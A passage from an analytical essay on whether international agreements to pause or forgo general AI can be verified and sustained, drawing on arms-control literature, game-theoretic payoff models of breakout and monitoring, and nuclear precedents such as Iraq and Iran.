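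Some defences of caution apply only to policies much milder than giving up general AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%. AI Futures Project thinks one country could hold back for a year or so at most, whereas an international agreement might gain years and potentially decades.

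## Whether rivals can trust an actor that keeps the means

An international agreement can delay general AI by years only if each party believes that the other will not use its capacity to build it. Schelling's point that a threat needs a promise applies here too. The threat "if you build, we build" restrains a rival only if the rival also believes the promise "if you do not, we will not".

A good hedge makes it harder to convince rivals that an actor won't build general AI (the assurance problem), because the same chips and staff would serve a secret plan to race. A rival that counts them can estimate how quickly the hedger could build general AI, but learns very little about whether it intends to. Fuhrmann's results suggest that a hedger has a lot to gain from making its restraint visible.

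### How much trust is enough

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that rivals need only modest confidence in each other. They describe the choice to build superintelligence as a trust dilemma, which is another name for the stag hunt in Carlsmith's example. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table has the 2 and the 0 the other way round, which contradicts their explanation and is probably a slip.) If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is the better choice when

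10 × *p* > 2 × *p* + 1 × (1 − *p*)

This is true when *p* is above one ninth, or about 11%. On these numbers, even poor verification would be enough.

The result depends heavily on the score of 0 for holding back alone, which is only slightly below the score for a mutual race. That doesn't fit Katzke and Futerman's assumption that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that a country would count being at a rival's mercy as a worst case. If holding back alone scores −50 instead, *p* has to be above 86%.

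A country with a hedge needs less confidence that its rival will hold back. Suppose the country has a 75% chance of answering a rival's breakout in time, which would leave it in a mutual race instead of at the rival's mercy. It then needs only 61% confidence. But the hedge may make the rival trust it less. If the rival has no hedge of its own, and seeing the other country's hedge lowers its confidence from 90% to 80%, it would do better to race.

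### Telling narrow from general AI

Some technologies are much easier to verify than others. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), explain this with two properties of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell the two uses apart. It depends on what the technology looks like, how far civilian and military development overlap, how owners deploy it, and how fast they could convert it. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look closely when distinguishability is low, and if integration is also high, they will see a great deal that is unrelated to the inspection.

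Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 weapon technologies. States failed to reach agreements on almost every technology that was both hard to distinguish and widely used, a combination the researchers call the dead zone.

| | Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range ballistic missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections |
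| **Many uses** | Warships: agreements that rely on intelligence or limited inspections | Anti-satellite weapons, drones, cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

In the late 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union tried to ban anti-satellite weapons. But a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify that the Shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might reveal too much about American military and civilian activity in space.

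Nuclear plants are also hard to assess from outside, but inspectors who visit one learn little about the rest of a country's forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspections to steal nuclear industrial secrets. They also saw that inspections could assure the Soviets that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, giving them less reason to attack.

If an actor promised to build only narrow AI, inspectors would have to distinguish narrow from general AI, whatever it was used for. A few tests may be enough to tell the finished systems apart, but the means of building them overlap heavily, and the owner of a well-connected computing cluster could switch it from one to the other in days. A secret general AI project would also have no customers who might reveal it.

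Narrow and general AI are both highly integrated into the economy. Narrow AI is already used in advertising, medicine and weapons, and China aims to integrate AI into 90% of its economy by 2030, according to The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026). An actor that gave up general models would remove them from its economy, but inspectors looking for a hidden general model would still have to search data centres full of narrow systems.

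Vaynman and Volpe put AI as a whole in the dead zone. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), they extend the argument to general AI and reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors from such an agency would probably need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the models, and they think few states would allow that.

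### Whether a superintelligence project would stand out

Katzke and Futerman accept this argument for AI in general but think superintelligence is an exception. A project to build it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see. No economy could depend on a system that did not exist yet. Inspections would therefore reveal little else if the developer kept its training clusters away from the computers that run military AI. If they are right, such a project belongs with ballistic missiles in the table.

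Their claim about size applies better to a crash project on new sites than to a developer that already has the chips. In the earlier worked example, after two years of algorithmic progress, a fleet a quarter as large as the one Meta used for recommendations and advertising could finish its training run in 16 days. A run that short, on part of an existing fleet, would hardly be visible from space. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge in a footnote that more efficient algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make control harder.

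The claim about integration holds for the product but may not hold for the place where a developer builds it. A narrow-only developer might use the same data centres and laboratories to serve its customers, and perhaps its country's armed forces. A hedger could avoid this by keeping its reserve in a separate building. Idle chips draw little power, and an inspector could check the building's power use without learning anything about the narrow systems elsewhere.

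Vaynman and Volpe describe how two look-alike technologies became easy to tell apart. In the early 1960s, the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s, they had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos at remote sites and left the space rockets above ground. They did this to protect the missiles, but governments could make such choices for verification too.

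Katzke and Futerman therefore seem right about a project whose owner wants others to see it, but too optimistic about one whose owner wants to hide it. A separate reserve also has drawbacks, since its owner can't rent it out and it gives an attacker an obvious target.

### What inspection gives away

A government with nothing to hide about its AI may still refuse inspection. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a bargain between a state that could arm and a rival that wants to monitor it. Monitoring must be close enough to deter the state from cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the rival would gain more by using the information to attack or arm than by keeping the deal. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

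Suppose inspections need at least a 70% chance of catching a secret training run to deter one, but inspections with more than a 60% chance would show the rival how to disable every cluster. Then no level of openness works for both sides. If better-designed inspections could reach 80% without exposing the clusters in this way, any level between 70% and 80% would work.

In the model, a state needs closer monitoring the faster it could arm and the more it would gain by arming. Coe and Vaynman give the example of a state that is proficient in nuclear technology, whose secret programme would be likely to succeed quickly. An AI hedger deliberately becomes proficient, so the shorter its breakout time, the more inspection it must generally accept. Coe and Vaynman also expect a limit of zero nuclear weapons, which is the equivalent of allowing only narrow AI, to need closer monitoring than a limit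 of a hundred, because cheating would change the balance of power more.

Iraq after the Gulf War is an uncomfortable precedent for a hedger. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept the people who could restart them, and it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. To confirm that the programmes had stopped, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office responsible for hiding weapons work. The same office protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Iraq therefore obstructed the inspections that could have shown it had no weapons, although even complete access would not have shown that it had stopped wanting them. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

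A hedger might also want to hide how weak its reserve is. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections partly because they would reveal how far its military stocks had run down, and so how little its guarantee to defend France was worth. An AI hedger with ageing chips and few remaining experts would have a similar reason to keep inspectors out.

Better-designed inspections can ease the trade-off. Early in the talks that led to the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but later concluded that it couldn't accept them itself. It then proposed access to a single production site, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type without revealing technical details of permitted missiles.

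Inspectors of a narrow-only programme would have to see much more than this. They would need a list of every large cluster and a record of what each was running to check that nobody was training a general model. They would need to see a supposedly narrow model's training data, or test the model on unrelated tasks, to check that it was narrow. They would also need to know where the old general models were and whether anyone was running them, which can be done with only a few chips.

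These disclosures could reveal other secrets. Training data might show what a military system is for, and the location of stored weights would help a thief. Disclosing the hedger's training recipes might do the most damage, because they could shorten the rival's own breakout time.

### What the available checks can show

Accepting a check is evidence of good intentions only if an actor that planned to race would be less likely to accept it than an honest one. Suppose a rival thinks a hedger is equally likely to be honest or secretly planning to race. If 90% of honest hedgers and 60% of secret racers would admit inspectors to their declared sites, admitting them raises the chance that the hedger is honest only to 60%. If 50% of honest hedgers but only 5% of secret racers would remove the fast links from their clusters, removing them raises the chance to 91%. Refusing to remove them lowers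 the chance to 34%, even though half of honest hedgers would refuse.

The simplest check is to count chips. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, suggest comparing developers' declarations with chipmakers' production and sales records, then checking satellite images and electricity use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds records from the suppliers of other specialised data-centre parts. This works best while a few firms make nearly all the chips. Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told Congress that domestic chips made up 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, so American inspectors would also need reliable records from Chinese factories. Inspectors could learn the size of a reserve from an accurate count, but not whether its owner was content to wait or about to race.

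A data centre's power draw, heat and network traffic give outside monitors some idea of what its chips are doing, and cameras can show whether anyone moves or tampers with them. Inspectors can also check the building's design for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a rule that would suit chips kept as an idle reserve. Owners would have to switch off any AI hardware whose use inspectors could not verify, and inspectors would confirm that it stayed off.

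Chips in use are harder to check. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), checking everything a model does would probably take substantial access to data centres, and perhaps new or modified chips. The paper recommends building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites so that inspectors see fewer other secrets. Developers could also evade some checks by spreading training over many small clusters.

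Monitoring can alert a rival when the owner switches its chips on, but it can't show in advance whether the owner will. If inspectors report a restart, or the owner expels them, the rival has most of the breakout time left to respond. When the breakout time is very short, the rival gets little warning even if the owner accepts every inspection.

Training records show what developers have been teaching their models. Choussat and Khoja suggest that inspectors could restrict which abilities developers may improve. Permitted work might include safety training, medicine and formally verified code (code with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification), though a rival might distrust any work on code. Complete records would be good evidence that nobody had trained a general model so far, but an actor that complied while keeping the option to build one would have the same records until the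 day it started.

Choussat and Khoja's main proposal, Whole-Lab Inspection, would make it harder to leave things out of the records. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to messages, work logs, code and data on chip use. They could question employees and use AI agents to search the files. Companies already collect much of this information, so the proposal needs no new technology. Resident inspectors from the American nuclear regulator are a partial precedent, though they work for their own country's government.

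Whole-Lab Inspection probably comes closest to revealing intent, because engineers preparing a breakout would have to discuss it. But a government might make the decision, and its leaders could keep it secret until they needed the engineers. Inspection also can't reveal the plans of future leaders, who might think differently.

One objection is that inspectors would take trade secrets home. Choussat and Khoja reply that rivals can already get most of them through hacking, informers and staff who change jobs. They also note that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. But reading a laboratory's code and experiments might teach inspectors how to build general AI, while counting warheads does not teach them how to build warheads. If both sides had the same access, neither could keep a secret lead, but both might be able to break out faster.

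Steps that are expensive to reverse can reassure a rival, even one that expects the hedger to change its mind. A hedger could remove fast links, convert data centres so that they can run models but not train them, or give up some of its chips. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, discusses leaving AI infrastructure vulnerable to attack to reassure rivals. He notes that this works only if rivals believe they could do enough damage to deter misbehaviour, and that a country cannot maximise both its protection and its vulnerability.

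Most of these steps reassure rivals by lengthening the time the actor would need to build general AI, so an actor that takes too many of them no longer has a useful hedge. Deleting stored weights would be a large sacrifice, but it would do little to reassure rivals because deletion is so hard to prove.

Even a step that requires a large sacrifice may change few minds. Mueller expects reputations to change slowly, because foreign observers can almost always find something that fits their existing suspicions.

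### Reading China's aims

Observers can read China's AI policy in different ways. In April 2026, Chan testified to a House committee that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI to improve a wide range of industries and services, not to achieve general AI. If he is right, part of the American case for racing is mistaken.

Other readings of China's latest five-year plan support him. German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* finds that the plan prioritizes the broad use of AI rather than focusing only on frontier research. Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued", although Chinese developers had made seven of the 28 top-ranked language models. The spending figures also fit. Chan reports that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in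 2026 alone.

But Chan also says that the focus on applications comes partly from a shortage of chips and capital. China might drop that focus once the shortage ends, and it is working hard to make its own semiconductors, an effort Chan compares to the Manhattan Project. He adds that some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do talk about achieving general AI.

The plan's wording is ambiguous too. It says China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* describes this as the first explicit reference to general AI in a major national policy document, and reads "explore" as a sign of caution. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* points out that the Chinese term does not necessarily mean what "artificial general intelligence" means in English. A commenter on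 *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan* prefers the translation "general-purpose" AI and says the phrase has appeared in Chinese AI plans since 2017. Whatever the phrase means, the plan also calls for developing general-purpose models alongside industry-specific ones, so China has not limited itself to narrow AI.

Signals from November 2026 are just as mixed. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. After meeting Xi Jinping, President Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, though China's record of the meeting adds little detail. The US and Chinese governments had agreed in September to set up a formal dialogue on AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'*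 (2026). Meanwhile, the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

Chan's reading seems right about what Chinese policymakers put first in 2026, but it is a weak basis for predicting what they will do later. China would invest in applications, general models and chip factories whether it had a lasting preference for applied AI, was racing but short of chips, or was deliberately hedging. Once chips became plentiful, a government that mainly wanted applications would use most of the new ones to serve factories and hospitals, whereas one that had been waiting for its chance would use many more of them to train general models. American analysts could watch for that difference, but they would have trouble seeing it without access to the data centres.

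## Why mutual restraint can wear out

An agreement to forgo general AI can weaken even while both sides keep it. If two rivals go on buying chips for narrow AI, each year both become able to build general AI faster should they decide to break the agreement.

The political scientist Robert Powell gave the standard account of how expected changes in power undermine bargains. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), he asked why states fight at all, since war destroys part of what they are fighting over and a peaceful division could leave both better off. One reason is that a state cannot commit in advance to keep a promise after it becomes stronger.

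Suppose two states are dividing a territory, and a war would destroy 20% of its value. The rising state has a 30% chance of winning a war now but will have a 60% chance next year. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 70% of the remaining 80%, or 56% of the original value. If it waits, the rising state can demand the 48% it could then expect from a war, leaving the declining state with 52%. The rising state would promise to ask for less, but it would have no reason to keep that promise next year. A declining state that cares mainly about the long run therefore attacks. If the rising state's chance of winning rose only to 50%, the declining state would keep 60% and prefer peace. With these numbers, it attacks only if the rising state's chance increases by more than 25 percentage points.

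Powell finds the same logic where striking first brings an advantage. A state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, which itself shifts power toward the rival. Two countries that have stopped building general AI are in a similar position, since each month that one complies is time the other could use to get a head start.

### A fixed gap and a shrinking window

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* applies this reasoning to a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. Both continue safety research but stop improving their models, whether by research or by copying, so the gap between their best models stays the same. The agreement does not limit chips, so their computing capacity still doubles every six months.

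A follower that started to cheat in month 24 would have 16 times as much compute as at the start of the pause. Under the model's square-root rule, its own research would run four times as fast at the same level of capability. Its catch-up time, calculated much as for a leader that halts alone, falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two. This fall is less than fourfold because the follower also catches up by copying, which extra chips do not speed up in the model.

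The leader's response window is the time its rival needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart. In Powell's example, one state gains on the other. Here, the two countries' models would rank the same in month 24 as on the first day, even though the leader would have lost half its response window.

An inspection standard that worked in the first month could therefore fail later. Inspectors who had promised to detect any breakout within a year might take ten months to detect one that began in month 12. They would have kept their promise, but the follower would already have overtaken the leader.

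### What each country gains by cheating

Whether the agreement holds depends on what each country expects to gain from keeping or breaking it. Gan gives survival a value of 1 and full strategic control a further value of 4, which the countries share equally unless one breaks the agreement and no other responds. He multiplies the total by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, then subtracts what the country loses by building or waiting.

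| What happens | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 90% × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| A country breaks out and its rival does not respond in time | 80% × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 60% × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| A country waits while its rival builds | 80% × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

These payoffs make the situation a prisoner's dilemma, unlike Carlsmith's stag hunt. Each country does better by building, whatever the other does, so without monitoring both build and each gets 1.0 instead of 2.5.

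Monitoring changes the calculation because a country that is likely to be found out may get only the race payoff. In the game, each country pays for monitoring in advance. If inspectors would find a secret project at an average rate of *m* times a month, their chance of finding it within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). If they find it in time, the other country restarts and the cheat gets 1.0. If they do not, it gets 3.2. Cheating stops being worthwhile when

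3.2 × e^(−*mw*) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mw*)) ≤ 2.5

This requires a detection chance of about 32%, or *mw* of at least 0.383. With a 12-month window, *m* has to be about 0.032, so detection would take 31 months on average. Such slow monitoring is enough because a party caught cheating loses much more than it would have gained by succeeding.

The countries will also accept only so much monitoring. Holding back is worth 1.5 more to each of them than racing, and Gan assumes that monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 × *m*, so neither will accept an *m* above 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056. At that rate, monitoring deters cheating only if the window is at least 0.383 ÷ *m*, or 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, enough monitoring to deter a breakout would reduce each country's payoff by more than the agreement adds.

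Powell describes a similar limit in nuclear deterrence. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried about the expense of staying ready to answer a Soviet attack at any moment. If that went on indefinitely, he wrote, "the cost would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. He seems to have thought deterrence would work, but that the United States might not be able to afford it forever.

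The table shows how Gan's window shrinks if the leader can restart immediately. The last column shows what each country gets from the agreement after paying for the least monitoring that deters cheating.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Payoff after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
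| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 18.9, the payoff from mutual restraint falls below the 1.0 that each country gets from a race. Monitoring could still deter cheating after that, but both countries would refuse to pay for it.

Even before month 18.9, the monitoring gives little protection against a government that misjudges its chances. At the minimum level of monitoring, 68% of breakouts would succeed. With a 12-month window, raising the chance of timely detection to just 50% would lower each country's payoff by about 1.56, more than the gain from cooperating. The agreement therefore relies on governments making roughly the same calculation as the model.

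### What moves the date

The date of 18.9 months depends on several inputs, and Gan varies them one at a time.

| Change from the main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and verify it | 25.5 |
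| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of the control in a race | 10.8 |
| The follower gets 41% of its initial progress from copying, not 81% | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | Never holds |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The countries are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | Never holds |

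Matched safety research helps because it makes holding back safer. Gan estimates from his simulations that it cuts the risk of catastrophe in a 36-month pause by about a third. If the 10% risk in the game falls to 6.8%, cooperation is worth about 2.6 instead of 2.5. Cheating becomes less tempting, and both countries will pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. The agreement still lasts longer than in the main example even if checking the safety work raises the cost of monitoring by as much as 27%.

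A stronger rival shortens the agreement because it relies less on copying and more on its own research, which speeds up as compute grows. A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind would need only 4.4 months to catch up at the start of the pause. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, the two countries could at least begin an agreement, because a window of 3.45 months would be enough.

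If the countries have equally good models, any secret progress immediately puts the country that cheats ahead. How long the other has to respond depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. That size is uncertain, which also makes it hard to say how long a leader can hold back alone.

Unequal prospects in a race also weaken the agreement. If a follower expects only 45% of the control after a race, cooperating would also give it at most 45%, while a successful breakout would still give it everything. An agreement that froze a large American lead might therefore be less stable than one that gave China a larger share of the benefits.

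### Why a slow restart also weakens the agreement

Each month of restart time cuts the leader's response window by a month and, in Gan's example, shortens the agreement by about four months. A poorly maintained hedge may therefore endanger the agreement as well as its owner, because the rival is more likely to get away with cheating.

A narrow-only actor's delays would probably be longer than the one or two months that Gan tests. The earlier example of a breakout allowed one month for the decision and two for assembling chips and staff. If the leader had kept its general models and could resume research after those three months, it would need the follower to take at least 9.89 months to catch up. By interpolation between Gan's figures, the agreement could hold until about month 7.

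If the leader had deleted its models while the follower kept its own, and the leader needed the full 166 days of the faster example to train a replacement, it would need a catch-up time of more than 12 months, and the agreement could not hold even at the start. If both had deleted their models, a secret breakout would also take longer, and the leader would regain some of its time to respond.

A larger reserve of chips speeds up both an open restart and a secret breakout, so two countries that both expand their reserves may gain nothing. Deciding faster to respond doesn't speed up a breakout, because a country that plans to cheat can take as long as it likes to decide. The other country's response window starts only when the secret work begins. Governments could lengthen that window by agreeing in advance on what evidence would justify a restart and who could order one.

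### When the threat to restart is believable

Monitoring deters a breakout only if the country that discovers one would restart in response. In Gan's main example it would, because joining the race is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. More generally, restarting is worthwhile when the share of control it recovers, multiplied by the chance of surviving the race, is worth more than the extra building cost and danger. In the example, the recovered control is worth 60% × 2, or 1.2. The extra building cost subtracts 0.6 from this, and a 20-percentage-point rise in the risk of catastrophe subtracts another 0.2.

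The threat to restart fails if governments think a race is dangerous enough. With the other numbers unchanged, restarting is worth less than waiting once the risk from a two-sided race is above about 53%. A country that would rather let its rival win than join such a race has no credible threat against cheating. The cheat would still go on to win even if inspectors found its secret project on the first day.

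The risks in Gan's simulations of AI development are far higher than those implied by the payoffs in his game. Racing from the start gives an 80% chance of catastrophe, whereas a 36-month pause that both countries keep lowers it to 2.3%. At those levels of risk, the leader would not restart at first. Its threat to race would become credible only after 6.1 months of safety research had made a race safe enough, and by month 10.4 the monitoring would cost too much. Deterrence could therefore support the agreement only between those two points. Reaching the first looks difficult, because both countries would have to hold back for six months with nothing to deter cheating.

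A less risky race does not necessarily make the agreement last longer. When Gan assumes that a race carries a 28% risk, the threat to restart is credible from the outset, but cooperation is worth much less, and at the usual monitoring cost the agreement fails after about three days. Halving that cost extends it to month 5.3. Such an agreement seems to need governments that fear a race enough to give something up to avoid it, but not so much that they would refuse to join one.

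Public warnings that build support for restraint can also weaken a government's threat to race if a rival cheats. A leader who has told voters that racing would probably kill everyone will struggle to convince the rival that the country would race anyway.

### How much of the model to believe

Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs, and no data support them. The result is very sensitive to these values, since doubling the cost of monitoring rules out the agreement. His costs also cover only the resources that monitoring uses. They would be higher if they included Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security, because closer monitoring reveals more secrets. As the required monitoring doubles over the first two years, a government might refuse access for security reasons before it objected to the expense.

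Another assumption is that the follower gains something important by passing the leader for a time. In Gan's 36-month case, the leader still finishes first. If only the final winner mattered, the follower's breakout would achieve nothing and the agreement would need less monitoring. The assumption is more plausible if the follower could use a temporary lead to attack the leader's data centres or steal its research, and less plausible if new capabilities take years to have military effects, as Ding argues.

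The assumed doubling of compute every six months looks too fast for whole countries. It amounts to a fourfold increase a year, which matches OpenAI's growth through 2025 according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). But in the same article, Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute only tripled in 2025, and expects growth at the leading developers to slow once they use most of that stock. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year.

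At 2.6-fold growth, Gan's formula for equal rivals that need a 12-month lead puts the last month of the agreement at nearly 17 instead of 12.4. Growth might slow further during a pause, because general models bring in much of the money that pays for new chips. But a government worried about its response window might subsidise chips.

If research capacity stopped growing, the follower's catch-up time would stay at 12 months, and cooperation in the main example could last for as long as the other inputs stayed the same. A freeze on chips might not stop that growth, though, because better algorithms also allow more research on the same hardware.

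Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 improvements to training methods in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute it took to develop them. Researchers limited to eight H100s could have developed about half of them. A quarter needed hardly any training compute, because they were more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics.

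Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year during a chip freeze, and this had the same effect as tripling the number of chips, the agreement between equal rivals would last until about month 15, and the freeze would gain them less than three months.

That is probably too pessimistic. Barnett counted only the experiments in the published papers, not failed attempts or later tests at large scale. Counting innovations also gives a minor improvement the same weight as the transformer, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest gains depend on scale. The compute used for the more demanding innovations was growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a strict limit might slow progress more in future than it would have in the past.

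*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* tries to close this gap by restricting research on algorithms as well as large training runs. It still warns that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective. Narrow AI could contribute to such advances, since a permitted coding system could help a secret team do more research with the same chips.

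The model also covers only one round of decisions at a time. Gan points out that repeated renewals could strengthen cooperation, because each country would have more to lose by cheating. But if both could foresee that the agreement would fail in month 19, they would have less reason to keep it in month 18, and some reason to prepare for a race even earlier. The model also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. With a short window, a country might have to restart before it could check whether an alarm was true.

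The exact dates therefore deserve little confidence, but the direction of the effect is more robust. Gan proves that the follower's catch-up time falls towards zero as long as research capacity grows during the pause and the models stay frozen. Doubling the assumed time to develop the most advanced AI, from 18 months to 36, moves the end of the agreement only from month 18.9 to month 19.1. In every version he tests, stronger rivals also have less time to respond, unless a breakout has to achieve much more before it is decisive.

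This is a difficulty for proposals that rely on a long pause. AI Futures Project's Plan A would have the United States and China stop in 2035, with AI at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. That five-year pause is longer than any version of Gan's main example can support. The two governments would need cheaper monitoring, faster responses or slower growth in research capacity, and they would have to keep adjusting the terms as their hardware and algorithms improved.

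## Sudden breakout, preventive attack and rushed development

If governments do not adjust the terms in time, mutual restraint may end suddenly, with each side hurrying to build before the other. Schelling thought a world without nuclear weapons would always be close to such a scramble.

Nobody had a nuclear weapon in 1939, but by 1945 the United States had built the bomb and used it. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) took this as a warning about disarmament. Countries that had dismantled their bombs would still have the experts and probably some hidden plutonium, so they could rebuild their bombs much faster than they had first built them. He therefore cared less about whether a country had a bomb than about how many it could produce and how soon.

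Schelling called a world that had given up nuclear weapons but could rebuild them "a nervous world" in which "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis". If war looked likely, each government would expect the others to rebuild and would start too. The first to finish could bomb its enemy's laboratories while it made more weapons, or demand that the enemy let inspectors dismantle them. Every former nuclear power would therefore keep plans for rebuilding and a list of foreign plants to destroy.

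Schell expected the ability to rebuild nuclear weapons to make governments cautious. In *The Abolition* (1984), quoted in The New York Review of Books, he relied on every nation knowing that a breakdown "would be to no one's advantage". A country that cheated would only cause its rivals to rearm. McFarlane (1984) complained in a review that this was still a policy of deterrence. In a later essay, *The Power of Abolition*, Schell accepted that nobody could erase the capacity entirely. He wrote that if Russia broke the agreement, other countries could do nothing to stop it except rearm.

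Schelling also considered a promise to respond immediately if any country rearmed. Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, replied that Schelling overrated what a handful of bombs could achieve. They disagreed mainly about how much the first country to rearm could gain before the others caught up.

The ability to restart AI quickly supports Schell's argument if both sides have it. Two countries that could each run a stored general model within a day would gain little by restarting first. If only one had kept its models, it would have months to exploit its lead. Secrecy supports Schelling's argument, because a country cannot respond to a restart it does not know about.

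The value of being first by a few weeks depends on how fast AI is improving. If METR's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a country one month ahead has models that can handle tasks about 20% longer, which is hardly enough of a lead to disarm another country. But if AI made research ten times as fast, a month would bring as much progress as ten months do now, and the leader's models could handle tasks nearly seven times as long. Schell's argument therefore looks stronger for two countries that stop well short of general AI than for two that stop just before it.

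Schelling mentions that a "rearmament agreement" could calm a scramble to rearm by letting every side build a small arsenal under the existing inspections. Countries that could no longer hold back from general AI might similarly agree to restart development together, but they would have to work out the terms before the crisis.

### How Iran became a target

A country may attack its rival before the scramble begins if it fears losing. The most recent nuclear example is the attack on Iran, which halted a secret weapons programme in 2003 and then spent two decades improving its ability to enrich uranium. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026) reports that in February 2024 Iran's former nuclear chief, Ali Akbar Salehi, compared a bomb to a car and said Iran had made both the gearbox and the engine. By then Iran could have produced enough weapon-grade uranium for a first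 bomb within weeks.

This seemed useful at first. After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, American officials worried that pressure would push Iran to expand its programme. They twice persuaded European allies not to censure Iran at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In spring 2024 Iranian officials began threatening to build a bomb if Israel crossed certain lines. Israel struck Iran in April anyway, and again in October, when it destroyed Iran's best air defences and much of its capacity to make missile fuel.

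Iranian officials then made fewer threats, although they had more to fear. In *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, Brewer takes this as a sign that they thought the threats were inviting an attack. Meanwhile, Iranian scientists were quietly doing computer modelling, explosives and metallurgy work that could help them build a weapon, and they reportedly began exploring a faster route to a crude device. American and Israeli intelligence agencies detected the work. It became a key factor in Israel's decision to attack on 13 June 2025, although neither country's agencies thought Khamenei had ordered a bomb.

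The United States joined the 12-day campaign, which destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known operating enrichment plants. The enriched uranium survived in tunnels too deep for American bombs to reach. According to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade and enough for up to ten bombs.

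The larger war that began in February 2026 ended with a memorandum in June. Associated Press' *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) reported that the draft would require Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium. But the follow-up talks stalled, and on 12 November President Trump said the United States did not need a deal, according to Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

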